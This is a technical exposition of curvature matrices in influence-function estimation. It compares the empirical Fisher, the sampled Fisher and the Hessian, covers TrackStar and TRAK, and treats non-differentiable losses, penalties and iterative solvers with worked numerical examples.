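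The sampled Fisher is noisy when the model is confident. Suppose a binary classifier gives one label a probability of 0.99. The squared gradient in the logit is 0.0001 if the sampled label is the likely one and 0.9801 if it is the other. The average is 0.0099, and 99% of that comes from the unlikely label, which is drawn one time in a hundred on average. With 1,000 such inputs, the standard error of the estimate is 31% of the true value, and reducing it to 1% takes a million. The inverse of the estimate is also biased. For example, if the estimate is equally likely to be half the true F or one and a half times it, the inverse is on average a third too large.

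Drawing several labels per input reduces the noise, but each draw repeats the computationally intensive differentiation through the network. Kunstner and colleagues recommend computing the derivatives of the outputs once and using the formula JᵀAJ instead. They also warn against using the most likely label rather than drawing one, as some implementations do. For squared error, the most likely value is the prediction itself, so every gradient is zero.

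### Large vocabularies

A language model predicts a token (a word or part of a word) at every position in a text, so its classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the exact procedure needs about 100 million gradients for a single passage of 2,048 positions.

Sampling the labels from the model takes one backward pass per passage. The procedure draws a token at each position from the model's prediction, keeping the actual text as the context, and differentiates the summed loss on the drawn tokens. The cross-terms between positions average to zero, as they do between examples, so the outer product of the summed gradient with itself is an unbiased estimate of the passage's Fisher. With the training tokens as labels, the cross-terms average to zero only if the model's predicted distribution matches the true one.

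A large vocabulary is less of an obstacle if one needs only the product of F with a vector v, as in iterative methods that approximate F⁻¹g without storing F. The product is JᵀA(Jv), averaged over inputs. For a softmax, multiplying A by a vector u gives p ∘ u − p(pᵀu), where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. This takes a few operations per vocabulary token, even though A has 2.5 billion entries. It also averages over labels exactly, without enumerating them. *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* puts the compute for the whole product at about three times that of evaluating the model, compared with four times for the same product with the Hessian. However, an iterative method needs many such products for each test example.

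### The empirical Fisher as a Gauss–Newton matrix

Kunstner and colleagues reply to two arguments for using C as a curvature matrix. One is that C fits the formal definition of a Gauss–Newton matrix. If we treat q, the probability that the model gives to the actual label, as the model's output, then the loss is −log q. Its second derivative with respect to q is 1/q², so the Gauss–Newton matrix for one example is ∇q∇qᵀ/q², which equals ggᵀ because g = −∇q/q.

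Kunstner and colleagues accept the algebra but reply that this split throws away the useful curvature. The discarded term is −∇²q/q. For a single logit, the parts are:

| Probability of the actual label, q | Second derivative of the loss | Squared gradient | Discarded term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | −0.9702 |

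A Gauss–Newton matrix should approximate the Hessian better as the fit improves, but here the discarded term's share of the curvature rises from a third at q = 0.6 to 99% at q = 0.99. That term is multiplied by the derivative of −log q, which is −1/q and stays at or below −1 however good the fit. Kunstner and colleagues propose requiring that the gradient of the outer function can reach zero. Taken literally, this would also exclude the standard split for cross-entropy, whose gradient in the logits reaches zero only in the limit of infinite logits. But that gradient can get arbitrarily close to zero, so the bound on H − G still shrinks as the fit improves.

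The same split appears in recent work on influence. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) estimate the effect of removing an example from a single training step. Their formula multiplies the example's gradient by I − ηH for every later step, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. To make this computationally feasible, they replace H with the sum of gradient outer products, which they call the generalised Gauss–Newton approximation. They derive the replacement in an appendix by differentiating −log q twice and dropping the second derivative of q, on the grounds that q is often approximately linear in the parameters near their current values.

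That reason is not enough, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, whatever its second derivative. In logistic regression with q = 0.99, the dropped term is nearly all of the curvature. If the labels came from the model, the dropped terms would cancel on average, as in the information equality, because the terms for the two labels have opposite signs and 0.99 × 0.0098 equals 0.01 × 0.9702. Wang and colleagues cite Martens for the approximation, although Martens had objected to calling C a Gauss–Newton matrix.

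If the outer products understate the curvature, the formula will understate how much later training erases an example's effect. This may matter less in the main application than the derivation suggests, because language models often see each passage only once, so the gradients at each step come from text the model has not yet fitted. A token that such a model predicts with probability 0.99 will sometimes be wrong, and those errors produce the large squared gradients that are missing from a memorised training set.

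### The empirical Fisher near an optimum

The other argument is that C approaches F near the optimum. Kunstner and colleagues agree that it does if the model is correct and there are enough data to recover its parameters, since the training labels then behave like draws from the model. They object that many authors leave out these conditions and say only "near the minimum". The two conditions are also hard to meet together for neural networks. A network flexible enough to be correct usually has so many parameters that it can fit the training labels almost perfectly, and C then shrinks towards zero.

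Martens gives a one-parameter example of this. A model predicts θ for a single observation whose value is 0, and the loss is ½θ². The curvature and F are both 1, but C is θ², which approaches 0 as the fit becomes perfect.

Kunstner and colleagues also fit logistic regressions to 1,000 simulated points from two classes. When both classes had the same covariance matrix, the model was correctly specified, and C was close to F at the minimum. When the covariances differed, the model was misspecified, and C badly misrepresented the shape of the loss around the minimum. The misspecified classifiers still had at least 85% accuracy, so high accuracy is poor evidence that C can replace F.

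The other examples concern optimisation, where the average gradient is multiplied by an inverse matrix to choose the next step. In a linear regression with the correct model, dividing by F adapted the steps to the curvature, while dividing by C produced worse steps than the plain gradient. On real datasets, dividing by C worked well for a1a, gave steps of a poor size for BreastCancer, and for Boston housing prices sometimes gave a direction almost opposite to F's. The two classification runs started with every probability at ½, where C and F are equal, which favoured C at the start. These failures mostly occur far from a minimum, and influence is usually calculated near one, so the logistic regressions are more relevant evidence here.

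### Confident predictions on training data

In the binary case, the ratio of the output curvature q(1 − q) to the squared error (1 − q)² is q/(1 − q), the model's odds for the actual label. At q = 0.99, the curvature is 0.0099 and the squared error is 0.0001, so the ratio is 99. At q = 0.6, it is 1.5. If every example had the same ratio, using C would multiply all scores by the same number without changing their order. But real training sets contain both easy and hard examples, so the ratio varies and the distortion is uneven.

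Suppose a logistic regression has two features. Half the training examples have features (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1). All the labels are 1, and training stops when the model predicts them with probability 0.99 in the first half and 0.6 in the second. (It has to stop somewhere, because no finite parameters minimise this loss.) The logits are linear in the parameters, so H = F. For a test gradient of (−1, −1), the scores are:

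| | Example predicted at 0.99 | Example predicted at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training gradient | (−0.01, 0) | (0, −0.4) |
| Diagonal entry of F | 0.00495 | 0.12 |
| Diagonal entry of C | 0.00005 | 0.08 |
| Score with F | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Score with C | 200 | 5.0 |
| Score with C and damping of 0.01 | 1.0 | 4.4 |

The harder example has more influence with F, but with C the easy example appears to have 40 times as much influence as the hard one. Damping of 0.01 restores the order only because it is 200 times larger than the entry of C that it corrects, and damping of 0.001 would not be enough.

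C has a further problem when a model has more parameters than training examples. If the n training gradients are linearly independent, then gᵢᵀC⁺gᵢ = n for every example and gᵢᵀC⁺gⱼ = 0 for every pair, where C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. Every example therefore has the same self-influence, whatever its label. With the exact F for a binary classifier whose logit gradients are linearly independent, each self-influence reaches its maximum of n(1 − q)/q, which is far larger for an improbable label than for a probable one. Searches for mislabelled examples rely on this difference, which is lost with C. Damping restores some of it, as does projecting the gradients to fewer dimensions than there are examples.

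### TrackStar's curvature matrix

The largest influence calculations use training-label gradients. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduce TrackStar, which searches a pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens for examples that influenced an 8-billion-parameter model. For each training passage and each query, TrackStar does the following:

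1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the actual text and divide each entry by the square root of its estimated mean square, which the optimiser has already recorded.
2. Project the result at random to 65,536 numbers.
3. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a matrix of gradient outer products.
4. Scale the vector to length 1.

The score is the dot product of the two vectors. Both contain R^(−1/2), so R⁻¹ takes the place of H⁻¹ in the influence formula. R itself is a mixture:

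R = λR_eval + (1 − λ)R_train.

Here λ is a mixing weight, not damping. R_train comes from the gradients of training examples, and R_eval comes from the gradients of the queries with their target answers. Chang and colleagues set λ to 0.90 when searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and to 0.99 when searching the pretraining corpus, whose longer passages have larger gradients. They mix in the query gradients because the wording of the top results otherwise tended to resemble that of the question template. The mixture shrinks about 1,000 components shared by the queries.

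Chang and colleagues call the training part a Gauss–Newton approximation to the Hessian. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) corrects this, noting that the matrix is a compressed empirical Fisher because the gradients use observed labels. Even that description fits R_train better than R, since most of R's nominal weight is on the queries. The influence formula requires the curvature of the training loss, which does not include the queries.

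R_train follows an earlier method, TRAK, but the original TRAK differentiates log(q/(1 − q)) instead of the loss. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − q) times that gradient, so TRAK's matrix lacks the factor (1 − q)² that makes C shrink toward zero on confident predictions. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) reports that later versions of TRAK do use C when applied to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. One variant, D-TRAK, got its best results by replacing the target, which is the noise the network should predict, with zero. That changes C but would not change the Gauss–Newton matrix, which does not depend on the target.

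### The case for training-label gradients

Saving compute is a better reason to use C in influence estimation than in optimisation, because scoring already requires a training-label gradient for every candidate example. TrackStar computes each gradient once, stores it in projected form and reuses it for all later queries, so R_train needs no further backward passes. A sampled Fisher would need an additional backward pass for each example it includes. Kunstner and colleagues are right that the two matrices take the same compute from scratch, but here the gradients for C already exist. Still, F is an average, so a random subset of the corpus may be enough to estimate it.

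Another argument is that R is useful even if it estimates curvature poorly. Multiplying gradients by C^(−1/2) whitens them, making their average outer product the identity matrix. This shrinks the directions that dominate most training gradients, so the differences between examples count for more. Whitening helps a search method in the same way that giving little weight to common words helps a search engine. Kunstner and colleagues make a related suggestion, which they have not tested, that C may help optimisation because it measures the noise in the gradients. Whitening can justify TrackStar for finding related examples, but the derivation of the influence formula then no longer supports reading TrackStar's scores as the effects of deletion.

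Chang and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter model for 5,415 facts and searched the Wikipedia sentences for their sources. TrackStar found sentences stating the fact more often than earlier gradient-based methods did, but less often than BM25, a keyword-matching formula. Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence) of 0.401 when each query had about 300 candidates, and 0.001 on the full set. They attribute the failure largely to TRAK's choice of gradient and to its not scaling vectors to length 1. Neither depends on whether R uses training or sampled labels, so TrackStar's advantage over TRAK is not evidence for C over F.

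### Measured comparisons

The most direct test is an ablation by Mlodozeniec and colleagues. They computed influence scores for diffusion models with sampled targets and with training targets, using the same layer-by-layer (Kronecker-factored) approximation. They evaluated both with the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted outputs and the actual outputs of models retrained on random halves of the data. Sampled targets did better, but the difference was relatively small.

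Mlodozeniec and colleagues were not surprised by this result, because in the version of the approximation they recommend, using training targets changes only the distribution of the targets. That version also avoids the low rank of the ordinary empirical Fisher. The worst-performing variant used training targets in another version, which averages the gradients over noise levels before taking outer products.

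The small difference may not carry over to classifiers. A diffusion model predicts random noise that changes each time an image is used in training, so it cannot memorise its targets the way a classifier memorises fixed labels. Uniformly rescaling the scores also leaves the LDS unchanged. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about training sets where a classifier assigns some labels a probability of 0.99 and others 0.6.

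The same work compares its recommended method, which uses sampled targets, with TRAK, which uses C. The recommended method had the higher LDS in every setting. TRAK was also more sensitive to damping and often failed completely when the damping was too small. This would be expected if some entries of C were far too small, but TRAK also uses random projections instead of the layer-by-layer approximation, so the labels may not be the cause.

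Sindlinger and colleagues compare TrackStar with K-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation to F, in language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Their comparison has the same limitation, since TrackStar also mixes in query gradients and K-FAC does not. *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* says that the empirical Fisher "is known to underperform in several settings", but it proposes replacing the Hessian with the exact Fisher and mainly compares those two. None of these experiments compares all three procedures.

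C can also fail for reasons unrelated to labels. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) tried an empirical Fisher built from 32 examples in a vision-language model, over about 600 million parameters. Multiplying the test gradient by the damped inverse barely changed its direction; the alignment before and after was 0.987, where 1 means no change. A matrix built from 32 gradients has rank at most 32, so damping alone determined the result in almost every direction. Sampling one label for each of the 32 inputs would not have helped, because the resulting matrix would also have rank at most 32.

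## Losses and penalties that are not differentiable

The influence formula and the information equality both use second derivatives, and some widely used losses do not have them everywhere. The problem arises at kinks, where the slope of a function jumps, as the slope of |x| does at zero. An average of second derivatives over the training examples leaves out these jumps. The remedy depends on whether the kink is in the loss, the model or a penalty.

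### The Laplace distribution

The Laplace distribution with centre θ and scale b has density exp(−|y − θ|/b)/(2b), so its negative log-likelihood is

ℓ = |y − θ|/b + log(2b).

The median of the data minimises the average absolute error, so it is the fitted value of θ. Absolute error limits the pull of outliers, because a distant observation has a gradient of the same size as a near one. Ghosh and Jana (2026) write in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* that, in regression, this loss still gives little protection against examples with extreme inputs.

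For a Laplace distribution with location θ and known scale b, the score with respect to θ is 1/b for an observation y above θ and −1/b for one below. Its square is always 1/b², so the Fisher information F is 1/b². The second derivative of the loss is zero everywhere except at θ = y, where it does not exist. The average second derivative over a sample is therefore zero at almost every θ, and the influence formula would divide by zero.

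The expected loss has no such problem. If the data have density f, the expected gradient is (2P(y < θ) − 1)/b, because observations below θ contribute 1/b and those above contribute −1/b. It is zero at the median m, and its derivative there is

H = 2f(m)/b.

Each observation makes the slope of the loss jump by 2/b at its own value, and f(m) is the density of these jumps at the median. If the model is right, f(m) = 1/(2b), so H = 1/b² = F. The information equality therefore holds for the population, even though the second derivatives of individual losses are zero.

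If the data come from a standard normal distribution instead, the fitted b (the mean absolute distance from the median) is √(2/π) = 0.798, and f(m) = 0.399.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average of second derivatives | | 0 |
| Curvature of the expected loss, H | 2f(m)/b | 1.00 |
| Fisher, F | 1/b² | 1.57 |
| Empirical Fisher, C | 1/b² | 1.57 |
| n times the variance from F⁻¹ | b² | 0.64 |
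| n times the variance from the sandwich covariance | 1/(4f(m)²) | 1.57 |

The sandwich gives π/2, the known large-sample value for the median of normal data. Standard errors from F⁻¹ are 36% too small, and so are influence scores computed with F. Comparing F with C would not reveal the error, because every squared score is 1/b² regardless of the data. In an extreme case, the data are spread evenly over the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. Every θ between −1 and 1 fits equally well, so the curvature is zero, but F is still 0.44.

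Even with the right curvature, the formula predicts only an average effect of deletion. For 101 standard normal observations, it predicts that deleting one above the median lowers the median by 1/(2nf(m)) = 0.0124. Dividing by F instead gives 0.0079. After the deletion, any value between the old median and the next observation below it minimises the loss. Taking the usual midpoint lowers the median by half that gap. This averages about 0.012 over many datasets, but the standard deviation of the gap is about as large as its mean, so the prediction can be far off in any one dataset. Slightly reducing the example's weight would not move the median at all, because the middle observation remains the unique minimiser until that weight reaches zero.

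Computing H from data requires estimating f(m), for example from the share of observations within some distance of the median. Choosing that distance amounts to choosing how much to smooth the kink. Ghosh and Jana also use smoothing to extend their influence functions to error distributions with kinks. Their main assumption is that the density is strictly log-concave. They list the Laplace as an example, but it is only weakly log-concave because its log-density is linear on each side of the centre.

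### When the Fisher exists without second derivatives

The Fisher information for the Laplace distribution uses only first derivatives, and even those are missing at one point. The condition that makes it valid is differentiability in quadratic mean. It requires a score s such that, for a small parameter change h,

√p(y | θ + h) ≈ √p(y | θ) × (1 + ½hᵀs),

where the squared error of the approximation, integrated over y, shrinks faster than the squared length of h. Because the condition limits only the integrated error, a kink at a single value of y does no harm. The score then has mean zero, and F is the expected value of ssᵀ, as usual.

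*On optimal designs for non-regular models* (2018) describes the condition geometrically, through the squared Hellinger distance between two densities, which is the integral of (√p − √q)². In a regular model, the squared distance between the distributions at θ and θ + h is approximately quadratic in h, and F determines the quadratic:

squared distance ≈ ¼hᵀFh.

For two Laplace distributions with scale b whose centres are h apart, the squared distance is exactly 2 − 2(1 + u)e^(−u), where u = |h|/(2b). For small h this is close to u² = h²/(4b²), which gives F = 1/b² without taking a second derivative.

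The uniform distribution between 0 and θ fails this test. Its squared distance from the uniform distribution between 0 and θ + h, for positive h, is 2 − 2√(θ/(θ + h)), or about h/θ. This is proportional to h instead of h² because observations between θ and θ + h are possible only under the second distribution. With b and θ both 1, reducing h from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the squared distance about a hundredfold for the Laplace distribution, from 0.0024 to 0.000025, but only about tenfold for the uniform, from 0.093 to 0.0099.

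For the uniform distribution on [0, θ], the two sides of the information equality have opposite signs. The loss of any possible observation is log θ, so the squared score is 1/θ² and the second derivative of the loss is −1/θ². Using 1/θ² in the Cramér–Rao formula gives a minimum variance of θ²/n. But multiplying the largest of n observations by (n + 1)/n gives an unbiased estimator with a smaller variance, θ²/(n(n + 2)). For θ = 1 and n = 10, the supposed minimum is 0.1 and the actual variance is 0.0083.

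Influence scores also fail for the uniform distribution on [0, θ]. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the largest observation, where the gradient is 1/θ instead of the zero that the influence formula assumes. Deleting the largest observation lowers the estimate to the second largest, and deleting any other leaves it unchanged, but the formula predicts that deleting any observation lowers the estimate by θ/n.

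Differentiability in quadratic mean guarantees that F exists, but it does not justify replacing H with F when the model is wrong, because the condition depends only on the model's distributions, not on the data. For example, the Laplace model satisfies it whatever the data, yet with normal data F is 1.57 and H is 1.00.

### Hinge loss

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where the margin s is the model's output multiplied by the label, 1 or −1. The loss is zero when the margin is at least 1 and rises linearly below that, with a kink at 1. It is not a negative log-likelihood. If it were, e^(−loss) would be a probability, and its sum over the two labels would be the same at every output, but the sum is 0.74 at an output of 0 and 1.14 at an output of 1. The SVM therefore gives no label probabilities for computing F, and an influence calculation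 has to use the curvature of the loss itself.

Koh and Liang trained a linear SVM to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, with a penalty of 0.005 times the squared length of the weight vector. They first set the derivatives at the hinge loss's kink to zero and applied the influence formula, which considerably overestimated the effects of deletion. The second derivative of the hinge loss is then zero everywhere, so H comes entirely from the penalty and equals 0.01 times the identity. Each influence score is therefore 100 times the dot product of two gradients. Koh and Liang explain that the formula overestimates because the second derivative carries no information about how close an example is to the kink.

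An SVM with a single weight shows the error. Suppose 100 examples all have a feature of 1, with 90 labelled 1 and 10 labelled −1, and the penalty is the same as before. The best weight is exactly 1, where the loss on the 90 examples has its kink. Deleting one of the examples labelled −1 leaves the best weight at 1, because the slopes change too little to move the minimum off the kink. The influence formula instead predicts that the weight will rise by (1/100) × 1/0.01 = 1, to 2.

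Koh and Liang's remedy was to replace the hinge, for the influence calculation only, with the smooth function

t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)),

which approaches the hinge loss as t shrinks. They kept the weights of the original SVM. For a wrongly classified test image, they took the 100 most influential training images, removed each in turn, retrained, and compared the actual changes in the hinge loss with the predictions. The correlation was 0.95 with t = 0.001 and 0.91 with t = 0.1, and other test images followed a similar pattern.

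In the single-weight example, smoothing adds 0.9 × 0.25/t to the curvature. The predicted rise falls from 1 to 0.0044 with t = 0.1 and to 0.00004 with t = 0.001. As t shrinks, the curvature from examples exactly at the kink becomes very large, which holds their margins in place. This works well for an SVM, whose solution often depends on such examples. It would work less well for the median, because a very small t would hold the median at the middle observation, and the predicted change from a deletion would be almost zero.

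Koh and Liang conclude that one can train a model with kinks and smooth them only when calculating influence. Their evidence comes from a linear model with a convex objective. Their neural network used a smooth activation function, so that experiment did not test whether smoothing also works for kinks inside a network.

### Kinks inside a network

The ReLU activation function has a kink at zero, where a unit switches on or off. The earlier result that H and G have equal blocks within each layer follows from a recursion that Botev and colleagues derive. For one example, let K be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to a layer's weighted inputs, before the activation function. Working backwards from the output,

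K = BWᵀK′WB + D,

where K′ is the same matrix for the next layer and W contains the next layer's weights. B is a diagonal matrix of the activation function's slopes. D is also diagonal and contains the activation function's second derivatives, each multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that unit's activation. The corresponding Gauss–Newton matrix follows the same recursion without D. Away from its kink a ReLU has zero second derivative, so D = 0. Both recursions also start from the same matrix at the output, so H and G agree within every layer.

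The residual term R therefore consists only of blocks between layers, as in the earlier coin model with logit a × b. *Better Hessians Matter* calls such a matrix "block-hollow". Since R has a zero diagonal, its eigenvalues sum to zero. Unless R is zero, replacing H with G overstates the curvature in some directions and understates it in others. Layer-by-layer methods such as K-FAC already discard the blocks between layers, so for a ReLU network, replacing H with G adds no further error.

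All of this holds only where the derivatives exist. Botev and colleagues point out that the loss surface also has ridges where units switch on or off. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink, so its second derivative is zero on both sides and acts like a spike of zero width and area 1 at the kink itself. Averaged over many examples with kinks in different places, these spikes add to the curvature, as the jumps in the slope of the Laplace loss do.

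For example, suppose a model predicts ReLU(x − θ) and is trained with the loss ½(prediction − label)². The 1,000 inputs are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, and every label is ½. The best θ is 0, where the unit is active for half the inputs. The average second derivative, G and F all equal 0.5 there. But a small change in θ also moves some examples across the kink, which adds their prediction errors to the gradient or removes them. This changes the curvature by the density of inputs at the kink (0.5) times the mean error there (−0.5), or −0.25, so the curvature on a coarser scale is only 0.25. The table gives the changes in θ after removing inputs near 0.9.

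| Examples removed | Predicted with 0.5 | Predicted with 0.25 | First minimum downhill from θ = 0 | Lowest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0008 | −0.0016 | −0.0008 | −0.0018 |
| 20 | −0.016 | −0.032 | −0.033 | −0.034 |

The ordinary Hessian correctly predicts the effect of a single deletion if the refit starts from the old parameter and stops before it reaches a ridge. For 20 deletions, it predicts only about half the actual change, because the parameter crosses many kinks. The missing term is a mean prediction error multiplied by a second derivative, so it is part of R. If the model were correct, the errors at the kink would average to zero, and the coarse curvature would equal F again.

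Ghosh and Jana also apply their smoothing approach to ReLU networks. Many recent networks don't need this step. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU as the norm in modern architectures. GELU multiplies its input z by the cumulative normal probability Φ(z), and its second derivative is (2 − z²) times the normal density. This second derivative is 0.80 at zero, turns negative beyond √2 in either direction, and integrates to 1, as does the spike in the ReLU's second derivative. The Hessian of a GELU network therefore includes the kind of curvature that a ReLU network has only at its kinks. D is also no longer zero, so H and G can differ within a layer too.

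### Absolute-value penalties

Many models are trained with the penalty λ Σ|θⱼ| added to the loss, which sets some parameters to exactly zero. The loss itself can still be smooth, and then its H and F pose no new problem. But the penalty is not differentiable at θⱼ = 0, so the fitted parameters do not always change smoothly as the data change.

Suppose a model fits one parameter θ to ten numbers that have mean 1.05 and include a 2 and a 0. The loss for a number z is ½(θ − z)², and the penalty is λ|θ| with λ = 1. For positive θ, the slope of the mean loss plus the penalty is θ − 1.05 + 1, which is zero at θ = 0.05.

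If we now remove the 2 and keep the other numbers' weights at 1/10, the slope for positive θ becomes 0.9θ − 0.85 + 1. This is never zero, so the refitted parameter is 0. The removed number had a gradient of 0.05 − 2 = −1.95, and H is 1, since the penalty has no curvature away from zero. The plain influence step therefore predicts a change of −0.195, which gives a parameter of −0.145.

If the 2 loses its weight gradually, the fit initially falls at the rate the formula predicts, reaches zero when a quarter of the weight is gone, and then stays there. The formula's linear prediction continues below zero. For a new test number of 1, it gives a rise in loss of 0.185, almost four times the actual 0.049.

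A proximal step avoids this by approximating only the loss and keeping the penalty exact. For a starting point v and a curvature matrix D, the proximal operator returns the θ that minimises

½(θ − v)ᵀD(θ − v) + λπ(θ),

where π is the penalty. With one parameter, D = 1 and an absolute-value penalty, it moves v towards zero by λ and stops if it reaches zero.

*The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, a preprint by Omri Lev and Ashia Wilson, first takes the ordinary influence step with F and then applies the proximal operator:

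θ̃ = prox(θ̂ + (1/n)F⁻¹gᵢ).

In the example F = 1, so the influence step gives −0.145, which the operator turns into 0. This matches the refit, but only by accident, because the formula fails to return the original fit when no weight changes. In that case the influence step stays at 0.05, and the operator turns it into 0. With a mean of 3.05 and no change in weights, the fit would be 2.05 and the formula would return 1.05.

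The fit already includes the effect of the penalty, and the proximal operator applies it again. The preprint's proof wrongly sets the gradient of the loss alone to zero at the fit. In a penalised fit, only the combined slope of the loss and penalty is zero. In the example, the loss has a slope of −1 and the penalty has a slope of 1. The preprint's error bound for the step fails for the same reason.

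Wilson, Kasy and Mackey (2020), in *Approximate Cross-validation*, had earlier given a version that passes the test. It uses the gradient of the loss on all the remaining examples, not just the gradient of the removed one:

θ̃ = prox(θ̂ − H⁻¹ × (1/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼ).

With no example removed, the average gradient is −1, so the operator receives 1.05 and returns 0.05, the original fit. With the 2 removed, the average gradient is −0.805, so the operator receives 0.855 and returns 0.

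| Method | No change | 2 removed | 0 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit | 0.05 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Plain influence step | 0.05 | −0.145 | 0.055 |
| Proximal step in the preprint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proximal step of Wilson and colleagues | 0.05 | 0 | 0.055 |

The remaining difference between 0.055 and 0.056 arises because this version uses the Hessian of the full dataset. A variant that also removes the example from the Hessian is exact here because the loss is quadratic.

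*Influence Estimation in Statistical Models Using the Fisher Information Matrix* (Lev and Wilson, 2026), the retitled journal version of the preprint, presents a new accuracy analysis and again extends it to penalties with kinks. The error described here is in the preprint's formula. Running an implementation with all weights unchanged quickly shows whether it has the same error.

A common alternative is to apply the influence formula only to the nonzero parameters and hold the others at zero. Wilson and colleagues show how this can fail in cross-validation, which estimates a model's error by leaving out each example in turn. They use the same squared loss and absolute-value penalty, with λ set to the smallest value that keeps the fitted parameter at zero. For a large dataset, half of the possible deletions would make the parameter positive, but the restricted formula holds it at zero every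 time. The estimated cross-validation error then equals the training error, which omits an amount of order 1/n, as large as the correction that cross-validation is supposed to supply.

Wilson and colleagues prove that the error of their proximal version is at most of order 1/n² for every λ, if the objective is curved enough around its minimum and the loss's Hessian changes smoothly. They also compared the methods on a logistic regression with 150 examples and 151 parameters. With a strong penalty, all the methods came close to exact cross-validation. With a weaker penalty, the restricted influence formula became so inaccurate that it would have selected a badly wrong penalty, while the proximal version stayed much closer to exact cross-validation.

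The proximal step takes more computation than an ordinary influence step because, with many parameters, each deletion requires solving a small penalised problem. When Wilson and colleagues estimated sparse inverse covariance matrices for three biological datasets, it was still 14 to 27 times faster than exact cross-validation, with average relative errors below 2%. Halving the penalty on one of these datasets reduced the curvature of the objective, and the error rose to 14%.

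## Using the Fisher in place of the Hessian in neural networks

A neural network's outputs are rarely linear in its weights, so its Hessian H differs from its Fisher F by the residual term R, which combines prediction errors with second derivatives of the outputs. Most influence calculations on networks use F anyway, mainly for practical reasons. A damped F always has a stable inverse, and H often does not. It is less clear how much the substitution reduces accuracy, and the results of two recent sets of experiments seem to conflict.

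### Why practitioners substitute

H can have negative eigenvalues when training stops short of a minimum, and large networks usually have many eigenvalues close to zero. Damping does not reliably repair a negative eigenvalue. Suppose H has an eigenvalue of −0.01 in some direction and F has an eigenvalue of zero there. The damped inverses multiply a gradient in that direction by these factors:

| Damping λ | Factor with H | Factor with F |
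|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −111 | 1,000 |
| 0.009 | −1,000 | 111 |
| 0.011 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 10 |

Raising λ from 0.009 to 0.011 reverses the sign of a very large contribution to the scores. With F, the factor never exceeds 1/λ and falls steadily as λ grows.

F also takes less computation than H because it needs only first derivatives through the network. By the operation count mentioned earlier, multiplying a vector by F takes about three quarters as many operations as multiplying it by H.

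Neither advantage makes F the more accurate choice. As *Better Hessians Matter* points out, dropping R can discard useful curvature along with the instability.

### Fisher-vector products and iterative solvers

An iterative solver needs only the product of the curvature matrix with a vector v, so it never forms the matrix itself. For F, this product is JᵀA(Jv), as described earlier. A program computes Jv by forward-mode differentiation while it evaluates the network, multiplies the result by A, and applies Jᵀ in one backward pass.

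A Hessian-vector product instead differentiates the gradient along v. This includes the second derivatives of the outputs, and so it includes R.

To find x = (F + λI)⁻¹v, a solver can start from x = 0 and repeat the update

x ← x − α[(F + λI)x − v].

The bracket is zero only at the solution. If the products are exact, the updates converge for any positive step size α below 1/(σ + λ), where σ is the largest eigenvalue of F. Koh and Liang used a version called LiSSA, which estimates each product from a small random batch and averages several runs. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that researchers prefer LiSSA to the conjugate gradient method, another standard solver, because conjugate gradient performs poorly with noisy products. If v is the gradient of a test example, that example needs only one solve,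 because the dot products of x with the training gradients give all its influence scores.

The trouble is slow convergence in directions of low curvature. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after J steps has roughly the same effect as extra damping of 1/(αJ). For α = 0.5, J = 1,000 and no explicit damping, the extra damping is 0.002:

| Eigenvalue of F | Correct factor | Factor after 1,000 steps | Factor with damping of 0.002 |
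|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 83 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 394 | 333 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 488 | 476 |

With H, a single negative eigenvalue makes the method diverge. If the eigenvalue is −0.01, the correct factor is −100, but the method gives about +14,600 after 1,000 steps and about +2.1 million after 2,000. A smaller α delays the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

### Damping in practice

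F has no inverse when a network has more weights than its training data can determine, so users of F need damping or something similar. In directions where the curvature is far below λ, the damped matrix behaves as if the curvature were λ. (Damped scores therefore predict the effect of retraining with a penalty on moving away from the current weights.)

One alternative to damping is a truncated pseudo-inverse, which inverts eigenvalues above a cut-off and ignores directions whose eigenvalues fall below it. *Better Hessians Matter* uses a cut-off of 0.0001 in absolute value, on the grounds that damping would bias a comparison between curvature matrices. The cut-off is abrupt, so an eigenvalue of 0.00011 gives a factor of about 9,100 and one of 0.00009 gives zero. Damping of 0.0001 would give about 4,800 and 5,300 respectively.

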